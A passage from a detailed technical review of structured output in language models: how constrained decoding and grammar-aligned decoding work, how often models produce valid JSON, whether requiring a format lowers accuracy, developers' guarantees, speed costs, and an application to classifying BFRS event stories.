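| Lee and colleagues | JSON | 65.0 | 96.2 |
| Lee and colleagues | All four formats | 55.7 | 92.2 |
| *The Constraint Tax* | Small models, JSON | 61.5 | 100 |
| Chavan | Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | 78.6 | 100 |
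| Chavan | Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini | 92.9 | 100 |
| Chavan | Qwen3-4B | 100 | 100 |
| *The Structured Output Benchmark* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 95.6 |
| *The Structured Output Benchmark* | Gemini 3 Flash | 77.3 | 86.9 |
| *The Structured Output Benchmark* | GPT-5.4 | 86.9 | 80.8 |

The sources used different tasks, so the table can't be used to rank the models. Chavan's percentages are also coarse because each task counts for about 7 percentage points. A score of 78.6% means three failures, and 92.9% means one.

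Constrained decoding should bring every rate to 100%, but in several rows it did not. One possible reason is that some outputs reached their length limit before the JSON was complete. GPT-5.4's drop was seven of 115 outputs and could be chance.

### The usual failures

Many failures come from text around an otherwise good answer. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026), models had to turn doctors' notes into JSON and return nothing else. A very common error was wrapping the JSON in a code fence, a pair of markers that chat programs use to display code. The DeepSeek and Phi models always added one, gpt-oss:20b did so occasionally, and Mistral returned bare JSON every time. Other models added "helpful" text.

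Chavan's models also left out required fields or used the wrong type of value. On the receipt task, two of them wrote prices as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks or "$4.98", where the schema required a number. A program that adds up the prices might not accept either.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, gave models 1,319 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark and asked for a JSON object with the reasoning and the answer. An output counted only if the answer was right and a strict program could read it. With a short handwritten format request, GPT-4o scored 0% because it put a code fence around its JSON every time. The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 study the failures and rewrite the system message over several rounds. The new version explicitly banned fences, and GPT-4o's score rose to 95.2%.

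This is a large gain for anyone whose program is equally strict, but GPT-4o's mathematics did not improve. A more lenient program found the right answer in 95.7% of the original outputs, so removing the fence with a line of code would have worked about as well as the new prompt. Similarly, Gemma 2 9B rose from 0% to 87.4%, but 88.4% of its original answers were already right. A valid rate of zero can therefore mean that the program rejects one detail of the model's formatting.

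Other failures are harder to repair afterwards. For a more difficult set of problems, the original prompt suggested LaTeX notation, in which commands start with a backslash. The backslash has a special meaning in JSON, and only 47.4% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs were valid. With a rewritten prompt that requested plain text such as "sqrt(5)", the valid rate rose to 77.9%, and the share of outputs that were both valid and correct rose from 8.5% to 39.0%. Repeating the format request would not have fixed the conflict between LaTeX and JSON in the original prompt.

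### Constrained decoding step by step

Constrained decoding prevents format errors while the model is writing. The software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every allowed output. It then does the following for each token:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. The software finds the tokens that could still lead to a complete allowed output.
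3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks a token.

If p(t) is the model's probability for token t and A is the set of allowed tokens at this point, the new probability is

q(t) = p(t) / (sum of p(s) over all tokens s in A) if t is in A

q(t) = 0 otherwise

In the BFRS prompt, the grammar could allow only "Label: " followed by one of the twelve names and then the end of the answer. This would prevent the model from adding an explanation or inventing another category.

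The prompt should describe the format even when constrained decoding enforces it. Suppose a model is about to start a paragraph of prose, but the only two tokens the grammar allows have probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.0001. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.67 and 0.33, so a tiny difference between two unlikely tokens determines how the answer starts. Lee and colleagues left out constrained decoding without format guidance because it produced incoherent output.

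Galeone and colleagues tested that combination. Between 15% and 52% of outputs were both valid and correct, depending on the model, and more than half of Gemma's outputs were exact duplicates. These results are a poor guide to how constrained decoding performs with a proper format request.

### How masking can change the choice

Masking (steps 3 and 4) checks only whether a token can lead to an allowed output, not how likely the model is to produce one. *GrammarRL* (2026) describes this as a local decision, and masking can reverse the model's preference between two categories.

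Suppose that a model coding a BFRS story gives RIOT a probability of 0.4 and gives 0.6 to VIOLENT, the first token of VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION. After VIOLENT, however, it would complete the allowed label only 10% of the time. Otherwise it would write a name that is not on the list, such as VIOLENT_CLASH. The probability of the full allowed label is therefore 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Considering only complete allowed labels, RIOT's share is

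0.4 / (0.4 + 0.06) ≈ 0.87

Token-by-token masking gives a different result. Both first tokens can lead to an allowed label, so their probabilities stay at 0.4 and 0.6. Once the software picks VIOLENT, it allows only one continuation, and rescaling raises that continuation's probability from 0.1 to 1.

| Output | Model without constraints | Complete allowed labels, rescaled | Token-by-token masking |
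|---|---|---|---|
| RIOT | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Off-list names starting with VIOLENT | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |

The effect is even larger if the software always picks the most probable token. It would then choose VIOLENT every time, even though RIOT is by far the most probable allowed label.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem with Mixtral-8x7B in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked the model for a string of zeros and ones that ended in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. When they used masking to enforce a grammar that allowed only 00000 or a five-digit string starting with 1, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model was about equally likely to start with either digit, and if it started with 0, the only string allowed was 00000.

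Distorted token choices may also explain some poor results on practical tasks. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), where models generated records such as orders and invoices, constrained decoding helped weaker models but cut Hermes-4-405B's first-attempt accuracy from 92.5% to 35.0%. The paper attributes the drop to this distortion, which is plausible, but the drop alone does not establish the cause.

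### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park and colleagues proposed grammar-aligned decoding, which aims at the middle column of the table. Allowed outputs should keep the same relative probabilities that they have without constraints. *AdapTrack* (2025) writes this goal as

P(s | constraint) / P(s′ | constraint) = P(s) / P(s′)

for any two allowed outputs s and s′. In the example, the ratio is 0.4 to 0.06 both before and after applying the constraint.

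To achieve this one token at a time, the software has to multiply each token's probability by c(t), the probability that the model would go on to complete an allowed output after that token:

q(t) = p(t) × c(t) / (sum of p(s) × c(s) over all tokens s)

Here c is 1 for RIOT and 0.1 for VIOLENT, which gives probabilities of 0.87 and 0.13. Ordinary masking in effect sets c to 1 for every token that could lead to an allowed output, however unlikely it is to do so.

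Computing c is difficult because a JSON object can continue in too many ways to add up. Park and colleagues' method estimates it through repeated sampling. It first generates an output with ordinary masking and records how much probability the model gave to forbidden tokens. It then lowers its estimates of c accordingly and generates another output. The estimates approach the true values as the number of samples grows, but according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), they can take thousands of samples to begin converging.

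In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an approximation that needs less computation. They generated 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar and trained a small model to predict whether an output would be valid. Its inputs are the candidate token and the progress of the parser, the software that checks the grammar. On a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, the results were four to five times closer to the target than with masking, and about ten times closer than with Park and colleagues' method, which apparently did worse than masking at the number of samples tested.

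No approximation is necessary for a short list of categories. For the twelve BFRS labels, software with access to the model's probabilities can multiply together the probabilities of the tokens in each label, then rescale the twelve products so that they sum to one.

Matching the model's probabilities does not guarantee a better answer, though. If most of the off-list names in the example were VIOLENT_DEMONSTRATION, that was probably a wrong name for the allowed category. Masking would then happen to choose that category, while grammar-aligned decoding would favour RIOT. Özgü and colleagues' distance measure cannot show which method is more accurate.

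### Form and content

Chavan scored form and content separately. Each model did the 14 tasks without constraints and with two constrained-decoding programs, Outlines and XGrammar. The form score was the valid rate. The content score was the share of extracted values that matched the expected ones. For function-calling tasks, it was instead a mark for choosing the right functions and supplying their parameters.

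Both programs raised every model's valid rate to 100%. With XGrammar, the average content score rose from about 0.77 to 0.99 for the two Llama models and from 0.87 to 0.94 for Qwen3-0.6B. The other two models scored 1.00.

Some of this improvement probably comes from the scoring. On the receipt task, the models that had written prices as text got a content score of 0 without constraints and 1 with them. But "4.98" is the right price even in quotation marks, so the content score seems to have penalized formatting errors too.

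Constrained decoding could not fix a misunderstood task. One prompt required a web search and an email, and Qwen3-0.6B produced only the search under all three conditions. The schema allowed a single call, so the output was valid. Llama 3.2 1B produced both calls with XGrammar and got full marks, even though the text of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Chavan concludes that a gap in content remains and depends on model size. The examples support the first claim better than the second. With XGrammar, Qwen3-0.6B fell 0.057 short of a perfect score, which could result from scoring 0.2 on one of the 14 tasks and perfectly on the rest. The larger Llama 3.2 1B scored higher, but it belongs to a different model family, so size may not explain the difference.

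Larger tests also found that outputs can match the requested format and still contain wrong answers. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, no model got more than 80.4% of the values right, and enforcing the schema changed that measure by at most 3.3 points in the three models retested. In *The Constraint Tax*, constrained decoding raised the share of outputs that were valid but wrong from 49.5% to 88.9%. The share that were both valid and right stayed at 11% to 12%, so constrained decoding produced many more valid outputs but no more usable answers.

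### What the developers guarantee

OpenAI began offering schema enforcement in 2024. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that a new version of GPT-4o followed complex schemas 100% of the time, compared with less than 40% for an older GPT-4. OpenAI had also trained the new model to understand schemas better, so enforcement was not the only difference.

By 2026, the three main developers all offered such a service. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* promises responses that always follow the supplied schema, and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* makes a similar promise based on constrained decoding. In *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*, Google also uses the word "guarantee". The documentation lists several exceptions:

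- **Refusals.** If an OpenAI or Anthropic model refuses a request for safety reasons, its output may not match the schema. Both services flag refusals so that a program can detect them. This could affect a project like BFRS, because its stories describe killings and bombings.
- **Cut-off outputs.** If an answer reaches the maximum length, the JSON may be incomplete. Anthropic advises trying again with a higher limit.
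- **Capitalization.** Anthropic does not guarantee the capitalization of values from a closed list. A model might return "Conversation Topic 3" when the schema contains "Conversation topic 3". The change usually affects a letter after a space, so the BFRS labels, which use underscores, should be fairly safe.

Developers also support different parts of the schema language. Anthropic accepts neither limits on the size of a number nor recursive schemas, in which an object can contain objects of the same kind. OpenAI accepts both, but requires every field to be present and allows at most 1,000 listed values in a schema. Google accepts number limits, but *Structured outputs* warns that its service may reject very large or deeply nested schemas. A schema that works with one developer's models may therefore fail with another's, although a list of twelve labels is well within the limits.

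None of these guarantees covers the content. Google tells developers to check the values even when the JSON is syntactically correct. OpenAI warns that a model may invent values when the input has nothing to do with the schema, and suggests telling the model what to return in that case. In the BFRS prompt, the model can return the category OTHER when the input fits none of the others.

OpenAI's older JSON mode guarantees only valid JSON, not the right fields or values. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) compared enforcing the full schema, enforcing only JSON syntax, and enforcing nothing on about 100 tasks. Every model did best with the full schema enforced and worst with no enforcement.

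Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI structured outputs* (2024), called failures of format enforcement "rarer but more catastrophic", because a confused model can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output. OpenAI's current documentation similarly warns that a model in JSON mode may produce blank space until it reaches the length limit if the prompt does not include an instruction to produce JSON.

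Anthropic reduces this risk by automatically adding a description of the format to the system message, so users who write only a schema still get a format request as well as constrained decoding. The constraint applies only to the final answer, not to the model's reasoning before it, which matters for accuracy.

### Speed

Constrained decoding can take extra time when the software prepares a new schema and again at each token. The reported costs differ enormously.

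| Source | Method | Preparation | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chavan | XGrammar | 4–8 milliseconds per schema | 1.6–3.7% slower for four models, 8% faster for one |
| Chavan | Outlines | 2.0–4.9 seconds per schema on average, at most 19.5 | 9–13% slower for four of five models |
| Galeone and colleagues | JSON grammar in vLLM | not reported | 3.6–8.2 times as long |
| Özgü and colleagues | Park and colleagues' method | none | up to 20 times as long as masking |
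| Özgü and colleagues | Their own method | minutes of training per model | at most 1.25 times as long as masking |

Chavan treats the 8% speed-up as noise, so XGrammar may have almost no effect on generation speed. Galeone and colleagues measured the time for a whole answer, and their constrained runs included no format instruction, so the much larger slowdowns they report may reflect longer outputs as well as slower software. Their results are weak evidence that enforcing a format would slow generation several times over when the prompt describes that format well.

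Preparing a grammar is slow because tokens do not line up with the grammar's units. A label may span several tokens, and one token may contain the end of one unit and the start of the next, so the software must work out which tokens fit at each point. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing programs needed tens of minutes to prepare common grammars, and introduces a method about 18 times faster. These grammars are probably much larger than the schema for a typical extraction task.

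Anthropic also warns of a delay while it prepares a schema for first use. It gives up if this takes more than 180 seconds, and it keeps a prepared schema for 24 hours after its last use. OpenAI mentions a similar delay, although one note in its documentation limits the delay to fine-tuned models, which customers have trained further on their own data.

These delays hardly matter for a classification project. A researcher who codes 10,000 BFRS stories with the same twelve labels waits for the preparation once, and even Outlines' slowest case would add only 20 seconds to the whole job. The delay is more noticeable in software that creates a new schema for every request. With Anthropic's service, changing the schema also discards the cached prompt.

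## Does requiring a format make the answers worse?

A model can follow a format perfectly and still answer less accurately than it would in ordinary prose. The difference is the format cost:

format cost = accuracy with a free-form answer − accuracy with a required format

If a model gets 80% of questions right in prose and 74% in JSON, the accuracy drop from requiring JSON is 6 points. A negative drop means the format helped.

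The dispute over whether requiring a format makes answers worse began with models that are now obsolete. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free-form answers, answers to prompts that requested a format, and answers in JSON mode, in which software enforces valid JSON. The reasoning tasks included school mathematics and joining the last letters of four names. One classification task was to choose a patient's diagnosis from 49 diseases. The table shows percent accuracy for three of the five models.

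| Model | Task | Free-form | JSON request | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | School mathematics | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Last letters | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Diagnosis | 44.1 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | School mathematics | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Last letters | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Diagnosis | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |
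| Llama 3 8B | School mathematics | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Last letters | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | Diagnosis | 12.0 | 23.4 | 22.6 |

JSON mode lowered accuracy on both reasoning tasks for all three models, but it raised accuracy on diagnosis. Across four classification tasks, it beat free-form answers in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helped because it narrowed the possible answers and because free-form answers were harder to read, but they did not test either explanation.

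They also conclude that unreadable outputs were not the main reason for the losses in reasoning. This is convincing for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which lost 27 points in mathematics when asked for JSON, although almost all its outputs were readable. It is less convincing for Claude 3 Haiku, whose accuracy fell from 86.5% to 23.4% with 60% of its outputs unreadable, and for Llama 3 8B, whose accuracy fell by 26 points with 23% unreadable. For those two models, much of the apparent loss in reasoning may be due to unreadable outputs.

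### Why the order of the fields matters

On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode always put the answer field before the reasoning field. The model therefore had to choose an answer before it had written any reasoning. The two orders give the answer different probabilities:

p(answer | prompt) with the answer first

p(answer | prompt, reasoning) with the reasoning first

When the answer comes first, the reasoning comes too late to affect it. This probably explains much of the fall to 1.8%, because joining letters is much easier once the model has listed them.

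Suppose a researcher asks for BFRS labels in JSON with the field "label" followed by "reason". For the story about the schoolboys, the model has to choose between RIOT and VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION before it writes that the Rangers are a state force. If "reason" comes first, that fact is already in the text when the model writes the label. With constrained decoding, the grammar can fix the order, so whoever writes the schema may be deciding whether the model reasons before it answers. The order should matter less for models that reason before their visible output.

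### The objection about prompts

dottxt, the company that develops the constrained-decoding program Outlines, disputed the results in *Say What You Mean* (2024). As Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recount in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, dottxt's Will Kurt reran the experiments on the same datasets and found that structured output improved performance. Kurt blamed the earlier result on prompts that were not equivalent, so that the comparison changed more than the format. dottxt has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is a reasonable one.

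When Tam and colleagues asked for JSON without specifying the fields, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy in mathematics rose from 49.3% to 74.7%, close to its free-form score, and Claude 3 Haiku's rose from 23.4% to 87.0%. Requiring JSON therefore reduced these two models' accuracy very little by itself, and most of the loss came from the instructions about which fields to write.

GPT-4o mini, a newer OpenAI model, also did better with a fully enforced schema than with JSON mode. In mathematics, it scored 94.6% with free-form answers, 87.0% in JSON mode and 91.7% with an enforced schema. On the last-letter task, it scored 86.1% with an enforced schema and 83.1% with free-form answers.

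### Separating the request from the enforcement

In *The Format Tax*, Lee and colleagues tested whether answers get worse because a format is requested or because it is enforced. They used six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial models. The tasks were 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions, 500 logic puzzles and 500 writing assignments. Each model answered in free form and in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX.

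For each format, the researchers ran the same prompt with and without constrained decoding, so any systematic difference between the two runs must come from the masking. They also varied whether the prompt contained the grammar, two solved examples, or both. The XML, Markdown and LaTeX templates all put the reasoning before the answer, so field order does not explain the losses in those formats. A correct answer was counted as correct even if it broke the format.

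The open models averaged 61.5% accuracy on the three reasoning tasks in free form, 57.3% with a format request, and 55.7% with both a format request and masking. When the prompt included both the grammar and examples, the format request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by a further 1.6. Masking raised the valid rate from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not produce more right answers.

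The statistical tests also suggest that the effect comes from the request itself. Of the 72 combinations of open model, task and format, 39 showed a significant effect, and in 36 of those it was present with the request alone. Richer prompts did not remove it, so the models were probably not just confused about what the format should look like.

Lee and colleagues are right that the format request matters more than masking overall, but the averages understate masking's effect on mathematics in JSON. On that task, the six open models lost a reported average of 6.6 points without masking and 11.0 with it. Masking therefore added about 4 points, or roughly 40% of the total loss.

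The scoring method also affects how much a format requirement appears to lower scores. When a program compared the models' mathematics answers with the reference answers, the average drop was 10.1 points. When a language model judged whether the answers were equivalent, the drop was 6.6 points. The program had rejected correct answers, such as "10%" where the reference was 10, and these scoring errors accounted for about a third of the original estimate.

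The rest probably happens because a required format changes how much the model writes before it answers. In about 110,000 comparisons, 71% of the formatted outputs were shorter than the free-form ones, and the median change was a reduction of 162 tokens. Right answers became wrong least often when the length stayed about the same, and over 40% of the time when it grew or shrank the most. This is only a correlation, and questions that need a long free-form answer may be harder to begin with.

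Overall, 24.1% of right free-form answers became wrong when the prompt requested a format, and 25.9% did with masking. Many wrong answers also became right, so accuracy fell by only about 4 points. The researchers sampled tokens at random and report no rerun of the free-form prompt, so it is unclear how many of the changes are noise.

Formats also affected writing. When Qwen3-8B had to use LaTeX, its quality score, assigned by a language model, fell 13.7 points from the free-form score of 51.5. Removing the LaTeX commands before judging still left the score 10.1 points lower, so the markup's effect on the judge's scoring explains only a small part of the drop.

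### Which models lose accuracy

The table shows the average change in accuracy on the three reasoning tasks, in percentage points. For Claude and Grok, masking was available only in JSON.

| Model | Request alone | Request and masking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −4.9 | −4.3 |
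| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 |

The three newer commercial models gave answers that were, on average, no worse when the prompt only requested a format. Lee and colleagues conclude that structured output does not inherently make answers worse. This seems right, but they cannot tell what made these models more robust because the developers do not publish enough about the training.

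GPT-5.4 nano's average gain comes entirely from the logic puzzles, where JSON raised accuracy by 13.5 points, perhaps because a separate reasoning field made the model work through the clues more carefully. On the mathematics and science questions, JSON lowered accuracy by about 1.4 points on average.

Its large loss with masking comes from the three formats other than JSON. In JSON, masking left its accuracy about level with free form or slightly better, but in XML its mathematics score fell by 59.4 points. The model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained it to work with enforced JSON and that the training did not carry over to other grammars. The older GPT-5 nano did not have this problem with XML in mathematics.

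Yuan and colleagues also found little effect in GPT-4o, a larger commercial model. They had it answer eight reasoning tasks in plain text, JSON, XML and YAML, another notation for named fields, and kept the prompts as similar as possible. They also reworded the system message to separate the effect of the format from that of the instructions. They then tested statistically whether the format or the wording had a causal effect on accuracy, and they report no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

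The 48 comparisons cover only 24 combinations of task and format, each counted at two significance thresholds. The format had a significant effect in three of the 24 at the looser threshold and two at the stricter one, where chance alone would produce about one. One of the two effects at the stricter threshold was an improvement, from 94.0% to 97.7% on the last-letter task with YAML.

"No causal effect" is still too strong a conclusion. On a set of questions about computer operations, GPT-4o scored 25.0% in plain text and 33.0% in JSON. The test did not classify this eight-point difference as an effect, so it cannot rule out a drop of three or four points. The results do make a large, general drop unlikely for GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before answering, was even less sensitive to format, while several small models were more sensitive.

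In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) tested 11 models and found that constrained decoding often helped base models but often hurt instruction-tuned models on generation tasks. They suggest that the constraints force instruction-tuned models away from the natural-language patterns they tend to produce. Base models are less likely to answer in conversational prose, which may be why a fixed format helps them.

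### Reasoning first, formatting second

The simplest way to keep a required format from making answers worse is to let the model finish reasoning before the format applies. In two-step answering, the model first answers freely, and a second call converts that answer into the required format. Tam and colleagues found that this was nearly as accurate as free-form answering for most models, though the conversion occasionally introduced errors.

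Lee and colleagues tested two-step answering more thoroughly. Compared with answering directly in the format, it significantly improved results in 42 of 72 combinations of open model, task and format and significantly worsened them in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Turning on the model's built-in reasoning, which comes before the visible answer, raised scores by 9.2 points on average, but it significantly worsened results in 11 combinations and did not close the gap in writing quality.

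The two-step scores were often higher than the free-form scores. On the science questions, for example, Qwen3-8B scored 7 points higher with two steps than in free form. A second call that only converted the answer could not have raised the score above the free-form level, so it must sometimes have corrected or completed the first answer, or made it easier for the scoring program to find. Some of the 6.8-point gain therefore probably did not come from recovering lost accuracy.

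Two-step answering roughly doubles the number of tokens and takes longer. A faster method that uses fewer tokens is to ask for free-form reasoning followed by a small JSON object in the same output, and to start masking only when the model reaches the object. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) found that this method, from their own earlier work, added fewer than 15 tokens to the output. On the last-letter task, Llama 3 8B scored 71.0% this way and 2.0% when it had to reason inside the JSON object. Qwen3-8B scored slightly higher when it reasoned inside the object (79.6% compared with 76.4%), so both the size and the direction of the difference depend on the model.

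### A proof that masking cannot hurt

Nguyen and colleagues argue that masking has taken the blame for harm that comes from prompts. They distinguish three kinds of constraint:

- A format constraint fixes the layout, such as a JSON object whose answer field can contain any text.
- A validity constraint excludes answers that cannot be right, such as anything other than four letters when there are four names.
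- A reasoning constraint fixes part of the reasoning, such as the opening words "Let's think step by step".

A closed list of categories, as in BFRS, would be a validity constraint.

Their proof takes a fixed prompt and fixed reasoning and considers the right answer y, which consists of T tokens. Let Zₜ be the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at step t of that answer. Masking divides the probability of each allowed token by Zₜ, so

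P(y with masking) = P(y without masking) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z is at most 1, so if the constraint allows the right answer, masking cannot lower its probability.

Even with this guarantee, masking can make a wrong label more likely than the right one. In the invented BFRS example, masking left RIOT at 0.40 but raised VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION from 0.06 to 0.60, which would be the wrong choice if RIOT was right. Masking is at least as accurate as taking one unconstrained output and counting an invalid label as an error, but it can be less accurate than discarding invalid labels and trying again.

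The proof also leaves out the main way a required format can make answers worse, because it compares two ways of writing down an answer after the same reasoning. A model that has to reason in a JSON field may reason differently or more briefly. Nguyen and colleagues accept that a constraint on the reasoning itself can help or hurt. Requiring the step-by-step opening raised Qwen3.5-2B's score in school mathematics from 74.9% to 77.4%, but Qwen3.5-4B's score on competition problems fell from 62.2% to 55.6%. The second result varied a lot between runs and could be due to chance.

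The proof also counts an output as correct only if it exactly matches the required string. When Gemma 2 9B had to answer school mathematics questions in JSON, it scored 0% without masking and 86.7% with format and validity constraints. Only 0.2% of its unmasked outputs were readable, so most of the gain was probably in format rather than mathematics, as in the tests by Galeone and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues defend strict scoring by arguing that anyone who would accept JSON in a code fence should write a schema that allows the fence.

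The largest gain highlighted in the paper, 17.4 points, came from the validity constraint, which required exactly four letters. On the last-letter task, Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% both without masking and with a format constraint, and 71.0% with the validity constraint. In some cases the constraint corrected a real error, such as answering "oya" after listing the letters o, y, a and a. In others it only removed spaces, turning "h e n e" into "hene". The method is useful either way, but part of the gain comes from formatting rather than better reasoning.

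### The same quantity, read in opposite ways

In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) start from the same quantity Z and conclude that masking causes most of the damage. They measure the distortion at each step as log(1/Zₜ) and sum it over the output. The distortion is 0.69 if half of the model's probability is on allowed tokens, and 4.6 if only 1% is. JSON often forces a model to write a brace or quotation mark where it would have started a sentence, so the total can become large.

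A small Z means both that masking removes many errors, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, and that masking pushes the model far from what it would have written, as Reddy and colleagues point out. The BFRS example shows both.

As a remedy, Reddy and colleagues propose draft-conditioned constrained decoding, a version of two-step answering. The model first writes a free-form draft, then writes the final answer with masking and with the draft in the prompt. Having a finished solution in the prompt makes the model more likely to write the tokens that the format requires. For Llama 3.2 1B, the average share of probability on allowed tokens rose from 0.46 to 0.82.

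In a small example from Reddy and colleagues, the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x and return a JSON object containing only an answer field. With ordinary masking, it answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. With a draft, it correctly answered 14. Reddy and colleagues attribute the error to distortion, but the simpler explanation is that the model had nowhere to write the second step of the calculation in the JSON object and could write it in the draft.

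In the main experiment, the schemas for numerical mathematics put a list of steps before the answer. Drafting raised average accuracy across six models and four datasets from 32.9% to 43.5%, counting only answers that were both valid and correct. In school mathematics, the gain was about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.2 1B and 9 for Qwen2.5-14B.

Extra text accounts for some of this. When the researchers gave both methods the same total tokens on competition mathematics, the draft raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by 3.4 points, compared with 23.2 in the main experiment. Even when a draft was correct, converting it produced a final answer that did not count as correct between 16% and 27% of the time in the four models with reported figures.

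Reddy and colleagues then ran their own comparison of requesting a format and masking, using 500 competition mathematics problems. The request alone lowered scores by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and masking lowered them by a further 9 to 28 points. This appears to contradict *The Format Tax*, where the request lowered scores more than masking did. The next table adds results from their main experiment, in which an answer without masking counted only if it was also valid. All figures are percentages.

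| Model size (parameters) | Request alone, any right answer | Request alone, valid and right | Request and masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 41.4 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 3 billion | 50.3 | 30.0 | 33.4 |
| 7 billion | 71.2 | 40.4 | 43.6 |
| 8 billion | 38.0 | 27.0 | 28.6 |
| 14 billion | 70.8 | 47.0 | 47.6 |

Masking looks very harmful when any right answer counts, but it makes almost no difference or helps slightly when the answer also has to be valid, as the proof by Nguyen and colleagues would predict. The prompts in the two experiments may have differed a little, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap between the first two columns of results. Without masking, the models apparently gave many of their right answers outside the required format, so requesting the format seemed to do little harm partly because the models often did not follow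 the request.

This does not fully explain the disagreement with Lee and colleagues, who also accepted right answers in the wrong format. They used mostly newer models and had a language model judge whether mathematical answers were equivalent. The schemas also differed, and a list of short steps may restrict reasoning more than a single free-text field. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time.

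Reddy and colleagues also found that a stricter schema could lower accuracy. On school mathematics problems, requiring the answer to be an integer instead of text lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score from 81.6% to 63.0%. The 81.6% figure is doubtful, because the main results give 73.2% for this model and 81.6% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Starting from 73.2%, the drop would be about 10 points, which would still be a warning about validity constraints. It would not contradict the proof, which compares masking with no masking under one required format rather than comparing different schemas.

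### Where the two sides agree

All of these researchers now recommend giving the model some way to reason before it produces the formatted answer, at least when the task needs reasoning, but they disagree about why this helps. Lee and colleagues emphasize the request for a format, Reddy and colleagues the masking, and Nguyen and colleagues the difference between free-form reasoning and reasoning inside JSON.

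When Reddy and colleagues let a small reasoning model think freely and applied masking only to its final answer, accuracy fell from 63.2% to 51.2%. When a second model converted the reasoning instead, accuracy was 62.6%. The drop with masking may be an exception, because it comes from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and Lee and colleagues found that built-in reasoning nearly eliminated the accuracy loss on reasoning tasks.

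Studies also mostly agree that format requirements do little harm to simple classification. Schall and de Melo found that instruction-tuned models stayed stable on classification tasks when their output was constrained, even where they got worse at generation. Nguyen and colleagues had four models label film reviews as Positive or Negative, and restricting the output to those two words changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Lee and colleagues tested mostly tasks that required long reasoning, and they expect smaller effects on simple extraction.

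Even on the film reviews, accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points when the prompt asked for "Positive" or "Negative" but the software allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad". The labels in a schema should therefore match the labels in the prompt exactly.

The format's effect is harder to predict for the BFRS prompt. Many stories require little more than recognizing a bombing or an assassination, but the story about the schoolboys requires applying an exclusion rule. Because the prompt bans other text, the model can't work through that rule in its visible output. Even without JSON, a label-only format might therefore reduce accuracy on such stories, though probably less for a model with built-in reasoning. None of these experiments measured the effect on categories defined in as much detail as those in the BFRS codebook.

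## How often does a model name a category that is not on the list?

A model has more room to invent a category when it uses a codebook with many similar categories than when it labels film reviews as positive or negative. Halterman and Keith tested three codebooks that political scientists already use. BFRS has 12 categories, the Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC) sorts protests in the United States into 8, and the Manifesto Project sorts statements from party manifestos into 142. The median length is 28 words for a BFRS story, 437 for a CCC article and 16 for a manifesto passage.

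The four open models were Mistral-7B, Mistral NeMo 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B, which have 7 to 12 billion parameters. All date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current models, but the tests can still be run on any model.

### Tests that need no correct answers

Researchers can run four of the tests before anyone has coded a text by hand:

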